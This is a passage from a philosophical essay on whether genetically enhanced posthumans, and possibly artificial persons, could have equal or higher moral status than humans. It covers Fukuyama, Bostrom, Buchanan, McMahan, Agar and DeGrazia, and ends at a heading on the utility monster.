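Any single capacity comes in degrees, so a theory that relied on reason alone would invite people to rank one another by how well they reason. Fukuyama's holism is meant to avoid this. It also lets him argue that a change could be harmful even if it looked like an improvement. He thinks humanity's good and bad traits are connected, so people who were never violent could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. He fears that biomedicine will pursue simple goals such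 as relieving pain at the expense of genius, ambition or diversity. On this view, a posthuman could exceed humans in every capacity its designers cared about and still lack Factor X.

Smith objects that Fukuyama doesn't explain why complexity is good, or why natural ends are preferable to chosen ones. He also asks whether a loss of complexity from natural causes would damage human dignity too. This is a serious difficulty for the theory, because a baby with a severe brain disorder may lack most of the qualities in the bundle, while a posthuman might have nearly all of them. If a being needs the whole bundle, Factor X excludes some of the humans it was supposed to protect. If belonging to a species whose members normally have the bundle is enough, then species membership confers the rights, and Fukuyama still has to explain why it should.

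It is also unclear how much someone could change before losing Factor X. Fukuyama would permit genetic cures for Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis but would not let parents make their children taller or more intelligent. Smith considers the line between therapy and enhancement subjective. A reply to Fukuyama in the magazine Reason uses the example of engineers who find a gene for suicidal depression and suppress it. According to the reply, the next generation would still be human, since most people today are not suicidally depressed and are no less human than Sylvia Plath. Fukuyama could accept suppressing the gene as therapy. He worries about changes accumulating, and he thinks the danger is partly that each small step seems reasonable.

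Fukuyama's answers to Walker weaken the theory further. Walker asked whether Factor X would have denied rights to Neanderthals or Denisovans, an extinct group of archaic humans. Fukuyama said the case posed a real problem. He would want to stop people from taking their babies, but if they never developed past the mental age of seven, he saw a very strong argument against giving them the full set of rights, including the vote. He also suggested that animals may turn out to share parts of Factor X. These answers make rights depend on particular capacities. A posthuman could use the same reasoning to deny humans the vote, but it would need a further argument to claim them as property.

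### Replies to the argument from human essence

Bostrom (2004) answered the *Foreign Policy* essay the same year in *Transhumanism*, where he identifies three of its assumptions: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings with this essence can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove that essence. All three have to be true for enhancement to destroy the basis of equal rights.

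He doubts the first because the human gene pool is always changing and humans closely resemble other primates, but he is willing to set that aside. He answers the second by imagining a visitor from outer space who, like humans, is conscious and a moral agent. Nobody would deny her moral status because she lacked a human essence. He argues that the only defensible way to base moral status on an essence is to define it very broadly, perhaps as the capacity for moral agency. On that definition the third assumption is false, because a longer life, a better memory and more control over one's emotions would not stop anyone from being a moral agent.

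This defeats the claim that equal rights logically require a distinctively human essence. It also protects unenhanced humans in principle, since they are moral agents and the visitor would have the same duties to them as they have to her. Bostrom adds that equality in liberal democracies has always meant equality under the law, not equal ability, though how large a gap in ability legal equality could survive is a practical question. His reply doesn't show that posthumans would accept any of this, and he concedes that discrimination against or in favour of enhanced people is a legitimate worry.

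Hughes goes further and accuses bioconservatives of repeating the logic of racism. In his essay for Gizmodo, he says Fukuyama relies on a "fictional history" in which people granted one another rights because they recognised a biological bond. He compares the human species to the nation as the historian Benedict Anderson described it, an imagined community whose members feel like comrades even if some exploit others.

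The history of slavery supports Hughes up to a point. Slaveholders and slaves were biologically alike, as the children they had together proved, and Jefferson owned slaves throughout his adult life. A shared nature did not secure equal rights by itself, but it gave the opponents of slavery an argument. The best-known emblem of the British abolitionists shows a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" A human captive could not make that appeal to a posthuman and would have to invoke something else they had in common, such as being persons.

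The charge of racism has less force against the ban bioconservatives propose than against their theory of rights. A ban on creating posthumans takes nothing away from anyone alive, whereas racial exclusion denies rights to people who already exist. Annas and colleagues also worry that genetically modified people would themselves suffer unequal treatment or lose their human rights. But bioconservatives tie human rights to membership in the species, so it is unclear what rights a posthuman child would have if she were born despite the ban.

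The same theory would also protect humans poorly. If humans may give priority to their own species simply because it is theirs, posthumans could claim the same privilege. To rule that out, one has to name something about humans that posthumans would also have reason to respect.

The species concept doesn't supply that reason. Biologists use it to group organisms by descent and ability to interbreed, neither of which explains why torture is wrong. Bioconservatives cite other things when they explain why being human matters. Lev mentions pain and hunger, and Fukuyama writes that a common humanity lets all people potentially communicate and enter into moral relationships with one another. These are plausible grounds for rights, but an alien or a posthuman could share them, so species membership is at most a convenient sign that they are present.

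### The prediction of slavery or slaughter

Annas and colleagues rely on a prediction as well as a theory of rights, and the prediction could be right even if the theory is wrong. Writing five years after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, they predicted that cloning would lead to attempts to produce "better" children and that, if these succeeded, a new species or subspecies would emerge. The geneticist Lee Silver had already described a similar future, divided between the "GenRich" and the "naturals".

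Annas and colleagues argue that posthumans would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior, even as savages, and fit for "slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might see the danger and, if they could, kill the posthumans first. Annas and colleagues conclude that this potential for genocide makes species-altering experiments possible weapons of mass destruction. They dismiss the hope that everyone could have the same enhancements because, by their figures, fewer than a tenth of the world's people had access to contemporary medical care.

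A pre-emptive strike could happen even if neither side wanted a war. Humans who expected enslavement might attack in self-defence, and posthumans who expected that attack would have the same motive to strike first. Humans would probably have the advantage at first, because the first posthumans produced by altering embryos would be a few babies in human families. Annas and colleagues acknowledge that a new species could either destroy the old one or become its victim. Warnings that posthumans will turn on humans could make an attack on those children more likely.

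In his 2005 paper, Bostrom replies that in any society, one group might decide to enslave another. Modern societies prevent this with laws and institutions, which work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. The tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle unite to enslave the shortest tenth, but they don't.

The height example shows that a group can have the power to enslave others without forming a coalition to do so. However, people have rarely organised their loyalties around height, while they have organised them around race, religion and class, often with terrible results. The risk therefore depends largely on whether enhancement would be more like height or more like these other divisions. If people chose different enhancements as adults and mixed freely, it might matter as little as height. If rich families bought a package of traits, passed it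 on and married among themselves, they would look more like a caste. Bostrom's institutions would then have to restrain a group that probably ran many of them.

Annas and colleagues have little direct evidence that posthumans would be so cruel. They point to the human habit of using differences to justify genocide, which is a reasonable basis for worrying about beings descended from humans. But they don't estimate the risk, and posthumans might lack this habit or have a worse one.

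### What survives the replies

The replies show that rights do not need a human essence, but the red line is simpler than an argument about moral agency, and nobody has to assess anyone's mind before applying it. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *The Trouble with Transhumanism* (2006) objects to Hughes on these grounds, saying that his movement rejects the intrinsic and equal value of all human life. The article also says that the technology for a posthuman species is unlikely ever to exist, so its complaint concerns how people treat one another now. Anyone who makes rights depend on personhood has to find another reason to protect infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

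One could accept that being human is enough for full rights and still reject the bioconservative conclusion, because it might not be the only way to have them. All humans and all other persons would then qualify, including the disabled baby and the posthuman. Someone would still have to explain why being human is enough, but the explanation would no longer have to justify excluding anybody.

Fukuyama's point that human traits are connected also holds, and it does not depend on Factor X. Nobody knows which human emotions keep powerful people from mistreating weaker ones, or what would happen to sympathy if engineers removed aggression or fear. This is a good reason to be cautious about altering emotions, but a much weaker reason to oppose improving memory or extending life.

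A decision not to create posthumans would protect humans only if everyone obeyed it. If someone created posthumans anyway, humans would need to know what rights they had against them. A theory that ties rights to the human species would give posthumans little reason to respect those rights. Nicholas Agar also argues against creating post-persons, but his argument does not rely on a human essence.

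### The proposed treaty and present law

The Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, a treaty drafted by Annas and colleagues, would require states to pass laws, including criminal laws, against starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with embryos or reproductive cells that had been intentionally modified in an inheritable way. States would also have to oversee fertility clinics, and they could not exempt themselves from any provision. The accompanying article, though not the draft treaty itself, uses the term "crimes against humanity", arguing that both practices could count as such crimes because they might alter the essence of humanity. Annas and colleagues add in a footnote that making the practices international crimes of some kind matters more than widening the legal definition of crimes against humanity.

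They have two further arguments for a ban, though they can imagine exceptional circumstances in which cloning would be useful, such as a catastrophe that made everyone sterile. The first is that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign the species, so only a body representing everyone on the planet should decide. The second is the precautionary principle, under which people who propose a dangerous activity should have to show that it is likely to do more good than harm. A ban would shift the burden of proof to them, because they would have to get the law changed before proceeding.

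The treaty would leave several routes to posthumanity open. It covers reproduction, so it would not stop an adult from getting a brain implant or a gene therapy that affected only her own body, and it would not apply to uploads or synthetic AI. It would also forbid some things that have little to do with posthumans, such as correcting an inherited disease in an embryo. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama calls for a more flexible approach, in which national and international institutions would distinguish good uses of biotechnology from bad ones rather than permit everything or ban wide areas of research.

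No worldwide treaty of this kind exists. France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 to take up a ban on reproductive cloning, and almost all of the roughly 80 countries at the first meeting supported one. But the United States wanted the treaty to ban cloning for research as well. The process ended in 2005 with a nonbinding declaration.

The nearest equivalent is the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997. Its Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or therapy, and only if the aim is not to modify descendants' genomes. A later protocol forbids human cloning. According to *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, the convention is unusual among binding human-rights treaties because it concerns the species as well as individuals and society. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) counts 29 states that had ratified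 the convention, among more than 50 nations whose laws or regulations required restraint in heritable editing. The convention does not classify such editing as a crime against humanity.

China is not a party to the convention. Three children with edited genomes were born there in 2018 and 2019, and none of them is anything like a posthuman. Fukuyama told Walker that the barriers to such experiments were still fairly high, but he expected more experiments because the path was so obvious for somebody with money and ambition.

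## Whether posthumans could rank above persons

Hughes assumes, without defending it, that mental capacities beyond those of a person bring no further basic rights. If someone creates posthumans, the case for treating humans as their equals depends on this premise. Without it, beings who reason far better than humans might have a higher moral status than any human. In *The moral status of post-persons*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2013) reads Agar's view as implying that post-persons would be morally justified in sacrificing human lives. Whether a higher status would permit this is a separate question, which arises only if such a status is possible.

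### Buchanan's case for equality

Allen Buchanan (2009) gives the fullest defence of the premise, which he calls the moral equality assumption, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*. As Agar reports it, the assumption is that any two beings who qualify as persons are equal in moral status. Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, like the voting age, so exceeding it by more does not raise a being's moral status. A sixty-year-old passed the voting age long ago and a nineteen-year-old passed it last year, but each has one vote.

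On this view, moral status depends on whether someone has the capacity for practical reason and accountability at all, not on how well they exercise it. People already follow something like this rule. A careful judge reasons much better than a man who never plans more than a few days ahead, yet killing him would be as serious a wrong as killing her. A posthuman might foresee consequences that no human would notice and keep every promise it made, but Buchanan thinks it would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status".

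There is good reason to think this capacity works as a threshold. Once someone can understand reasons, other people should argue with her instead of manipulating her, need a justification for coercing her, and may blame her for what she does. All of this follows from her having the ability at all. If she learned to follow much more complicated reasons, others would have more to discuss with her, but it is hard to see what new protection she would acquire. In a later paper, *Still unconvinced, but still tentative*, Buchanan (2012) says that his position assumes a Kantian, respect-based view on which all and only beings who can be accountable for reasons have the high status of persons.

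Immanuel Kant distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged for something else of equal value, whereas a rational being has a dignity that has no equivalent. In a line from 1785 quoted in *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026), he calls autonomy the ground of the dignity "of a human and of every rational nature". He had more than humans in mind. Thirty years earlier, in a book on astronomy, he had speculated that the outer planets were home to beings with much better minds than ours. By the 1785 formula, those beings would have dignity for the same reason humans do.

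Agar thinks one could accept everything Kant concluded about humans and animals and still revise his view for a world with post-persons. Kant said the worth of persons is beyond comparison, but he was comparing them with each other and with things of lower status. If post-persons existed, their worth might be greater than that of persons. Kant's authority therefore does not settle the matter, although his idea that dignity belongs to every rational nature provides a reason for Buchanan's threshold.

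### Range properties

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American political philosopher John Rawls explained how people can be equal because of a trait that they have in unequal amounts. He used the idea of a range property, which everything within certain limits has equally, wherever it lies within them. In his example, every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close it is to the edge.

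A point lies inside a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin if the squares of its two coordinates add up to less than 1. For the point (0.1, 0.2) the sum is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and for (0.6, 0.7) it is 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.85, so both points are inside. The first is much closer to the centre, but it is no more inside than the second. The point (0.8, 0.7) is outside, because its sum is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13.

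Suppose someone could score the capacity for moral reasoning, and a being needed at least 10 points to be a person. Human persons might score between 10 and 100, and a posthuman 5,000. Scoring at least 10 is a range property with no upper limit, so a human with 11 points and the posthuman both have it. If moral status depends on this property, they have the same status.

Rawls based equality on two such capacities, which he called the moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. In his later work, he held that citizens are equals because they have both powers "to the requisite minimum degree" for cooperating fully in society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply this to artificial intelligence. They argue that neither power requires sentience,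 the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with the same moral status as a human. They do not think current systems qualify, and they expect engineers would have to build in the two powers deliberately.

Under the modest standard that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, a system would need abilities broadly comparable to an ordinary human's in the relevant respects, but not superintelligence. A superintelligent posthuman with both powers would also meet the standard, which gives it no higher rank for exceeding it by a wide margin. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not infer that human and artificial persons should have identical rights and duties, because the two would differ in what counts as the same individual, what they need to survive and why they cooperate. A machine that can restore itself from a copy might need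 less protection against being switched off than a human needs against being killed, even if the two were equals.

Rawls meant his later account for politics, however. He wanted citizens with very different religions and philosophies to be able to accept it, so he avoided controversial claims about what persons fundamentally are. The account supports making posthumans and humans equal citizens, but a posthuman could accept equal citizenship and still believe that posthumans matter more than humans.

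Range properties show that equality based on an unequal trait is coherent, but they don't explain why the inequality should be ignored. Points inside a circle can also be described by their distance from the centre, so someone still has to explain why being inside matters and distance does not. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (2014) ends a paper on unequal rationality with a dilemma about this and does not claim to have a fully justified answer. One option is to accept that differences in rational capacity bring some differences in status, so that people are equal in one respect and unequal in another. The other is to treat superior rationality above the threshold as a natural talent, which does not raise anyone's status and calls for some kind of redistribution. On the second option, a posthuman's superior reasoning would be a matter of luck, like being born with a good singing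 voice, and the posthuman might owe humans a share of what it gained.

### Strong and weak thresholds

There might also be a second threshold above personhood. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan's answer to fears about beings with a higher moral status than persons fails. Agar uses Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities, however large, raises moral status. Beyond a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference, but much larger ones could.

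Agar's example is a Spanish school that uses a test to place new students in introductory, intermediate or advanced classes. Two students may both be placed in the intermediate class even if one only just avoided the introductory class and the other narrowly missed the advanced one. A student whose Spanish improved by a much larger amount would move up.

If "moderate" improvements cover the whole human range above the minimum for personhood, weak thresholds would explain the equality of human persons just as well as a strong one. On the invented scale, a single strong threshold at 10 and two weak thresholds at 10 and 1,000 both give the same status to everyone who scores between 10 and 100. They differ only in the status they give the posthuman who scores 5,000. This is a serious problem for Buchanan, because the most familiar evidence for his assumption is that people do not rank one another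 by how well they reason, and that evidence comes entirely from humans.

Rawls's circle does not rule out a second rank either. A smaller circle of radius 0.5 can be drawn around the same centre, containing every point whose squared coordinates add up to less than 0.25. The point (0.1, 0.2) is inside both circles, and (0.6, 0.7) is inside only the larger one. Being inside the smaller circle is also a range property, and any number of other circles could be drawn in the same way.

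A language school, though, can put its boundaries wherever they are convenient. It might merge two classes because a teacher resigned, even though no student's Spanish had changed. Moral status is supposed to determine how others ought to treat someone, so there must be a reason for that treatment to change at one point on the scale rather than another. The teachers can also say what advanced students can do that intermediate students cannot, such as read a novel without a dictionary. Agar recognises that weak thresholds only allow for a status above personhood and do not show that there is one.

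### More inviolable than a person

Persons are already supposed to be inviolable, so it is hard to see how anyone could have stronger protection. McMahan (2009) replies in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* that hardly anyone believes in absolute inviolability. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but would accept doing so if it were necessary to stop others from killing a very large number of innocent people.

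He thinks they are right, because an absolute prohibition gives enormous importance to trivial differences. The mildest act that counts as torture is only slightly worse for the victim than some other act that does not count. If torture is absolutely forbidden, nobody may commit the first act even to prevent the worst catastrophe imaginable, but someone may commit the second to prevent a smaller catastrophe. The same difficulty arises for an absolute ban on killing, since some acts only just fail to count as killing.

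If inviolability comes in degrees, some beings could have more of it than persons do. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed those of humans by more than human capacities exceed those of the highest animals. He illustrates their status with invented figures. Suppose it were permissible to kill one innocent person only if that were the only way to save about 1,000 other innocent people from being wrongfully killed. It might then be permissible to kill an ordinary person to save 950 supra-persons, or 900. Killing one supra-person might be permissible only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

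Ordinary humans would still be very well protected on these figures. It would be wrong to kill one to save a dozen supra-persons, let alone to make supra-persons' lives more comfortable. McMahan remarks that most people are willing to have an animal killed for a slightly more enjoyable meal, so the gap he imagines between supra-persons and humans is tiny compared with the accepted gap between humans and animals. Agar expects the gap to be much larger, so that post-persons could permissibly sacrifice humans for great benefits as well as in emergencies.

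The example also mixes status with how much each individual would lose by dying. McMahan supposes that supra-persons have a greater capacity for well-being than humans and live longer, so each of them would lose more. Even if everyone's interests counted equally, saving 900 supra-persons could matter as much as saving 1,000 humans because as much was at stake. A fairer test of status would compare a human with a terminally ill supra-person who had only as much happiness left as the human did. It is much less obvious that the supra-person should have stronger protection in that case.

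McMahan also explains what each answer would imply for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Most people believe that these humans have the same status as everyone else. If they are right, even a very large difference in mental capacity need not create a difference in status, which supports counting supra-persons as equals. Those who would rank supra-persons higher because of their greater mental capacity have to explain why severe cognitive disabilities do not lower a person's status. Answering that all humans belong to the same species would not help much, because supra-persons might belong to a different one, and McMahan finds it odd that anyone should need a biologist to work out their moral status.

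### What the higher capacity could be

Buchanan's main challenge to believers in post-persons is to describe the capacity that would put post-persons above persons. In a passage Agar quotes, he warns against confusing "a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence", so he does not claim to have proved that post-persons are impossible. But he says the idea is not convincing until someone explains the higher threshold.

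McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about improvements to capacities that humans already have. The capacities that set humans apart may have developed gradually from those of animals, but they are now different in kind. However, he thinks further improvements might produce capacities that humans lack, just as self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged when several animal capacities improved together.

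His first candidate is libertarian free will, which a person can have only if earlier causes don't determine all of their choices. Many people have said that free will raises humans above animals, but many philosophers doubt that humans have the libertarian kind. If humans lack it and supra-persons would have it, those who had cited free will to rank humans above animals could hardly call it irrelevant to whether supra-persons rank above humans.

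But if free will is what raises a being above the animals, and humans lack it, then humans never ranked above the animals on that basis. Supra-persons would hold the rank that humans had wrongly claimed, not a new one above it. If humans' high status comes from something else, such as accountability, they may keep it, but then it is unclear why free will should place supra-persons above them.

McMahan also imagines supra-persons who could directly experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view. This might make them better moral agents than humans, who rely on empathy. But some people have great difficulty telling when a friend is upset, and nobody thinks they have a weaker claim not to be killed. Direct access to other minds looks more like dignity in the sense of excellence, which Bostrom separates from moral status. McMahan concedes that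 his speculations prove nothing, and offers them only to show that a relevant new capacity is conceivable.

Agar (2012), in *Why we can't really say what post-persons are*, recounts that the philosopher David DeGrazia pictured the world of 2145, in which unenhanced humans live alongside superior beings descended from humans through carefully planned genetic modification. Buchanan answered that these beings would be more morally admirable than humans but would not have a higher moral status. He also disagreed with DeGrazia about dogs, arguing that even the cleverest dogs lack even a weak capacity to be accountable for reasons. This matters because if dogs had a little of this capacity, the boundary between them and humans would depend on how much of it a being had, and a much larger amount might create another boundary above humans.

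Buchanan thinks DeGrazia faces a dilemma. He could give up the threshold and say that, among beings who are accountable for reasons, those with greater capacity have higher status. That would rank humans against one another as well as below posthumans, and few people who believe in equal rights would accept it. Or he could keep the threshold and admit that he has no account of where it lies.

DeGrazia maintained that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, points out that this presupposes that Buchanan's moral equality assumption is false. That assumption gives equal moral status to every being with the characteristics sufficient for being a person. A post-person would have those characteristics, so the assumption, taken literally, gives it the same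 status as other persons, whatever its other capacities. Neither DeGrazia's comparison nor Buchanan's assumption can therefore settle the matter without further support.

One test of whether a post-person would rank above a person is whether others would owe it something they do not owe a person. The philosopher Ronald Sandler, in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?*, holds that a being's status rises only if others come to owe it a new type of consideration. If scientists engineered mice that found ordinary handling stressful, they would have to handle those mice more gently, but only out of the compassion they already owed them. If scientists gave chimpanzees the autonomy of human adults, the chimpanzees would gain rights, a type of consideration they were not owed before.

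Sandler thinks humans could in principle rise in status too, but it is not obvious to him which capacities would raise it. He mentions a radically increased capacity for empathy and the elimination of physical dependencies and vulnerabilities. Invulnerability is an awkward example of higher status, because people would owe less protection to a being that nothing could injure than to a human. They might owe it a different mixture of respect, compassion and gratitude without it ranking above anyone.

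In his blog post *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a quantitative and a qualitative way that a being could rank above humans. In the quantitative case, the being would have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure and pain (as classical utilitarians believe), rationality, or the ability to flourish in friendship, work and play. But people are equal even though they differ in all of these. Nobody gives a moody person greater moral consideration than a calm one because she feels more joy and suffering. Schwitzgebel thinks a superhuman might still rank higher if it had so much more that the difference became one of kind. It might also have so much more at stake that its interests deserved greater weight in practice, but that could be true of a being with only equal status.

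A being might rank above persons qualitatively, by having a capacity that humans cannot conceive of. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and humans may be just as unable to understand some features of the world. Perhaps turtles deserve some moral consideration because they can feel, but less than humans because they cannot follow ethical norms. Future beings might have a further property, which Schwitzgebel calls Z, that gives them higher moral standing than humans. Anyone who thinks that only one property confers moral standing can deny that Z would count, but if several do, there is no clear reason to suppose that humans have them all.

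This seems right, but it is no reason to believe that Z exists. Even if Z exists, having it might entitle a being to something new without reducing what that being owes to humans. Humans have a capacity for moral agency that turtles lack, but this does not make it acceptable to torture turtles.

### Agar on why nobody can describe it

Agar thinks that philosophers will always fail to describe a status above personhood convincingly because of their audience's limits. He argues that if a cognitive capacity makes someone a post-person, beings without that capacity cannot properly understand it. Humans who really grasped how post-persons reason could reason that way themselves, however slowly and badly, and would then be post-persons. He compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. To really understand the theorem, someone must be able to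 reproduce the main steps of its proof with pencil and paper, not just report that arithmetic is incomplete.

People can often understand what an ability is for without having it, though. A historian who was born deaf can explain what perfect pitch is and why it is useful to a violinist. To judge whether a capacity matters morally, humans may only need to know what it allows a being to do and how that affects others. Agar could reply that a sheep has no idea what accountability is or why it matters. But a sheep understands no moral arguments, whereas humans understand many, including the argument for giving persons a higher status than sheep. If humans consider a proposed capacity and cannot see why it should raise anyone's rank, that is at least some evidence that it should not.

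Agar's explanation also makes his claim very difficult to test. He would expect people either to find a proposed criterion for post-personhood irrelevant or to be unable to propose one at all. He accepts that humans would be just as clueless if no higher status existed. So at best he has answered Buchanan's demand for a description, but he still needs a reason to believe in post-persons.

### From three levels to a fourth

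Agar's argument is inductive. He says many philosophers recognise at least three levels of moral status. Rocks are at level zero. He counts this as a level because people know what to do if they must choose between a rock and a person, but would not understand a request to sacrifice either a person or the concept of roundness. Sentient animals such as sheep and toads are at the next level, and persons are above them.

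Agar then argues that the capacities behind moral status have no upper limit. He thinks that practical reason is more like mathematics, which has no limit, than like knowledge of English, which nobody could improve on after learning everything that its speakers collectively know. Humans have encountered only a modest range of minds, and it includes three levels of status, so he argues that it would be surprising if the limitless range above contained no more. He calls this argument "moderately strong" and considers it stronger than the one behind the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, because his starts from three known cases and the search starts from a single planet known to have intelligent life.

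Three cases are a small basis for an induction, and only two of them involve beings that count morally in their own right, since rocks are at level zero. Sheep rank above rocks because they can feel, and persons rank above sheep because they can reason about what to do. In neither case did a being that already had practical reason gain status by having more of it, which is what Agar expects to happen to posthumans. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* raises a similar doubt about why post-persons should receive the kind of boost in status that animals could get from radical enhancement. At most, the examples support McMahan and Schwitzgebel's suggestion that status might rise with a new kind of capacity.

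A range can continue without limit and contain no further boundaries. Every real number is negative, zero or positive, and although the positive numbers go on for ever, there is no fourth category beyond them. Other ranges do contain further boundaries. A person who knew only ice, water and steam might correctly guess that more heat would produce a fourth state of matter, because a sufficiently hot gas becomes a plasma. Physicists can explain this change because they know what heat does to atoms. Nobody has a comparable explanation of how large increases in practical reason would affect moral status, so it is impossible to say whether they would produce a status above that of persons.

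Human persons differ greatly in how well they reason, yet they all have the same moral status. Agar treats this range as one wide level of status. Someone else could use it as inductive evidence for the opposite conclusion, that once a being is a person, better reasoning no longer affects its status.

### Deferring to wiser beings

Agar thinks that if enhanced beings sincerely concluded that they had a higher moral status than humans, humans should in principle defer to their judgement. He draws on the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that true moral claims are the ones people would agree to if they were ideally rational and informed. Enhanced beings would not be ideal, but they would know more than humans and reason better. Agar compares this to mathematics. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999..., with the nines repeating for ever, equals 1, but he believes it because better mathematicians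 do.

People have better grounds for trusting mathematicians that 0.999... equals 1 than they would have for trusting posthumans about moral rank. Let *x* be 0.999.... Then 10*x* is 9.999..., and subtracting *x* leaves 9*x* = 9, so *x* = 1. Anyone who knows some school algebra can follow this, even if fully justifying the steps takes more work. People trust mathematicians about harder results partly because they have been able to check easier ones, and because independent experts usually come to agree. Mathematicians also have nothing to gain if 0.999... turns out to be 1. Posthumans who decided that they outranked humans would be ruling in their own favour, and by Agar's account they could not explain their reasons to those humans.

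Agar defers only to sincere beings, which excludes liars but not beings who deceive themselves. Aristotle, one of the best reasoners of the ancient world, owned slaves and was probably sincere when he argued that some people are slaves by nature. Greater intelligence can help someone notice a bias, but it can also help them find better arguments for what they already want to believe.

Humans are not impartial either. McMahan considers the view that there is only one high threshold, with humans above it and all animals below, "too congenial to be true", and suspects that it comes from self-interest, conceit or favouritism. This is a fair reason to be wary of the human sense that nobody could matter more than a person, but it doesn't show that somebody could, since that belief may be correct even if it is convenient.

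Posthuman testimony would be more credible if it went against the posthumans' own interest, for example if they discovered still more capable beings and concluded that those beings outranked them. It would also be more credible if posthumans with very different abilities, including some who would fall below the proposed line, reached the same conclusion independently, or if posthumans had already persuaded humans of other moral truths with arguments that humans could check. A posthuman whose only evidence was its own superior insight would be asking for much more trust than mathematicians do.

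Such beings do not yet exist. Agar bases his prediction of what they would say on his induction from rocks, animals and persons, so deferring to them now adds nothing to that argument.

### Why accountability matters

The dispute depends largely on why the capacities of persons give them their status. If practical reason confers status because it is valuable, it is hard to see why having much more of it should never be worth more. Humans might then be equals only because the differences among them are too small to matter, and a posthuman could have enough more practical reason to rank higher. This would make weak thresholds plausible.

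The other possibility is that practical reason matters because it allows beings to justify themselves to one another. A posthuman can owe an explanation to a human who can ask why it treated her as it did, understand the answer and object to a bad one. However much better the posthuman is at giving explanations, its skill does not change either party's standing in the relationship, just as a brilliant lawyer who signs a contract is as bound by it as the client. This interpretation gives Buchanan the argument he needs that more practical reason above the threshold does not raise moral status, and the argument does not depend on how much humans happen to vary.

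This argument has a weak point, because posthumans might act for reasons that no human could follow. They could then be accountable to one another in ways they could not be to humans. But humans would still understand what was at stake in being owned, and could still ask for a justification. Adults are in a similar position when they argue with lawyers and doctors whose work they only partly understand. A posthuman whose reasons were too difficult to explain would know that the human could not assess them, and would therefore have a reason to be cautious about acting on them at the human's expense.

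Nothing in the debate proves that a status above personhood is impossible. Humans could all be equal and still rank below another kind of being, and some new capacity might confer that higher status. But nobody has yet described a capacity that clearly would, and the mere possibility is a poor reason to take away someone's freedom. Posthumans who claimed a higher rank to justify subordinating humans would have to show that they had it, even if humans could not prove such a rank impossible.

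## Whether greater interests could justify subordination

Even if posthumans and humans had equal moral status, posthumans could have much more at stake. If morality always favours whoever has the most at stake, that difference could justify posthumans in using humans.

### DeGrazia's interests model

David DeGrazia, who imagined the post-persons of 2145, tentatively prefers a view without ranks of moral status. He considers a sinking lifeboat that holds four people and a dog, all of whom will drown unless one goes overboard. Even most defenders of animals agree that it should be the dog. The reason may be only that the people have more to lose, as in the choice between saving a human and a rabbit.

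DeGrazia thinks that anyone who ranks persons above animals in moral status should also rank post-persons above persons. His own interests model holds that every being that can feel has equal moral status, so posthumans would not have a higher status than unenhanced humans. Differences in interests and capacities could still justify treating them differently.

Thomas Douglas replied in 2012 that this should not reassure anyone, because stronger interests could have the same effects as higher moral status. In his view, people dislike being outranked because they don't want others to have stronger moral claims than they do. They may fear that hospitals would refuse them basic treatment to give enhanced people sophisticated treatment, or that enhanced people would have such strong claims to political influence that they could rightly exclude everyone else.

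Some philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan, weight a being's interests by its status. Suppose a human and a posthuman both need the last hospital bed, and the human has a status of 1 and an interest in the bed of strength 10. The posthuman's claim is 30 if it has three times the human's status and an equally strong interest, or if it has the same status and an interest three times as strong. The human's claim is only 10, so the posthuman gets the bed in both cases.

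But a higher status would strengthen every claim the posthuman made, while the strength of its interests would vary from case to case. If the posthuman had a sprained wrist and the human a burst appendix, the human would have the stronger interest, and under equal status she would get the bed. In slavery, the slaveholder often wants comfort or profit, while the slave stands to lose control of her whole life. A posthuman would have to show that it had more at stake than the human in the particular case.

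Douglas also argues that humans' wish not to be outranked is no evidence that they couldn't be. DeGrazia wants a theory that doesn't rest on self-serving intuitions, so he cannot defend his model on the grounds that it keeps humans from being outranked. Douglas is right about this, but the model has other support. It explains the lifeboat case, and it isn't self-serving for humans to accept it, since they would have to give up their claim to a higher status than animals. Douglas is sympathetic to the model for other reasons too.

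Agar says that his criticisms of higher status also apply to this model. He thinks humans cannot understand what would put a being above personhood, so presumably they could not understand what would make its interests stronger either. The claim about interests seems less plausible, because a human can understand that a posthuman would live longer or feel pain more intensely, even if she cannot imagine its pleasures.

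### The utility monster

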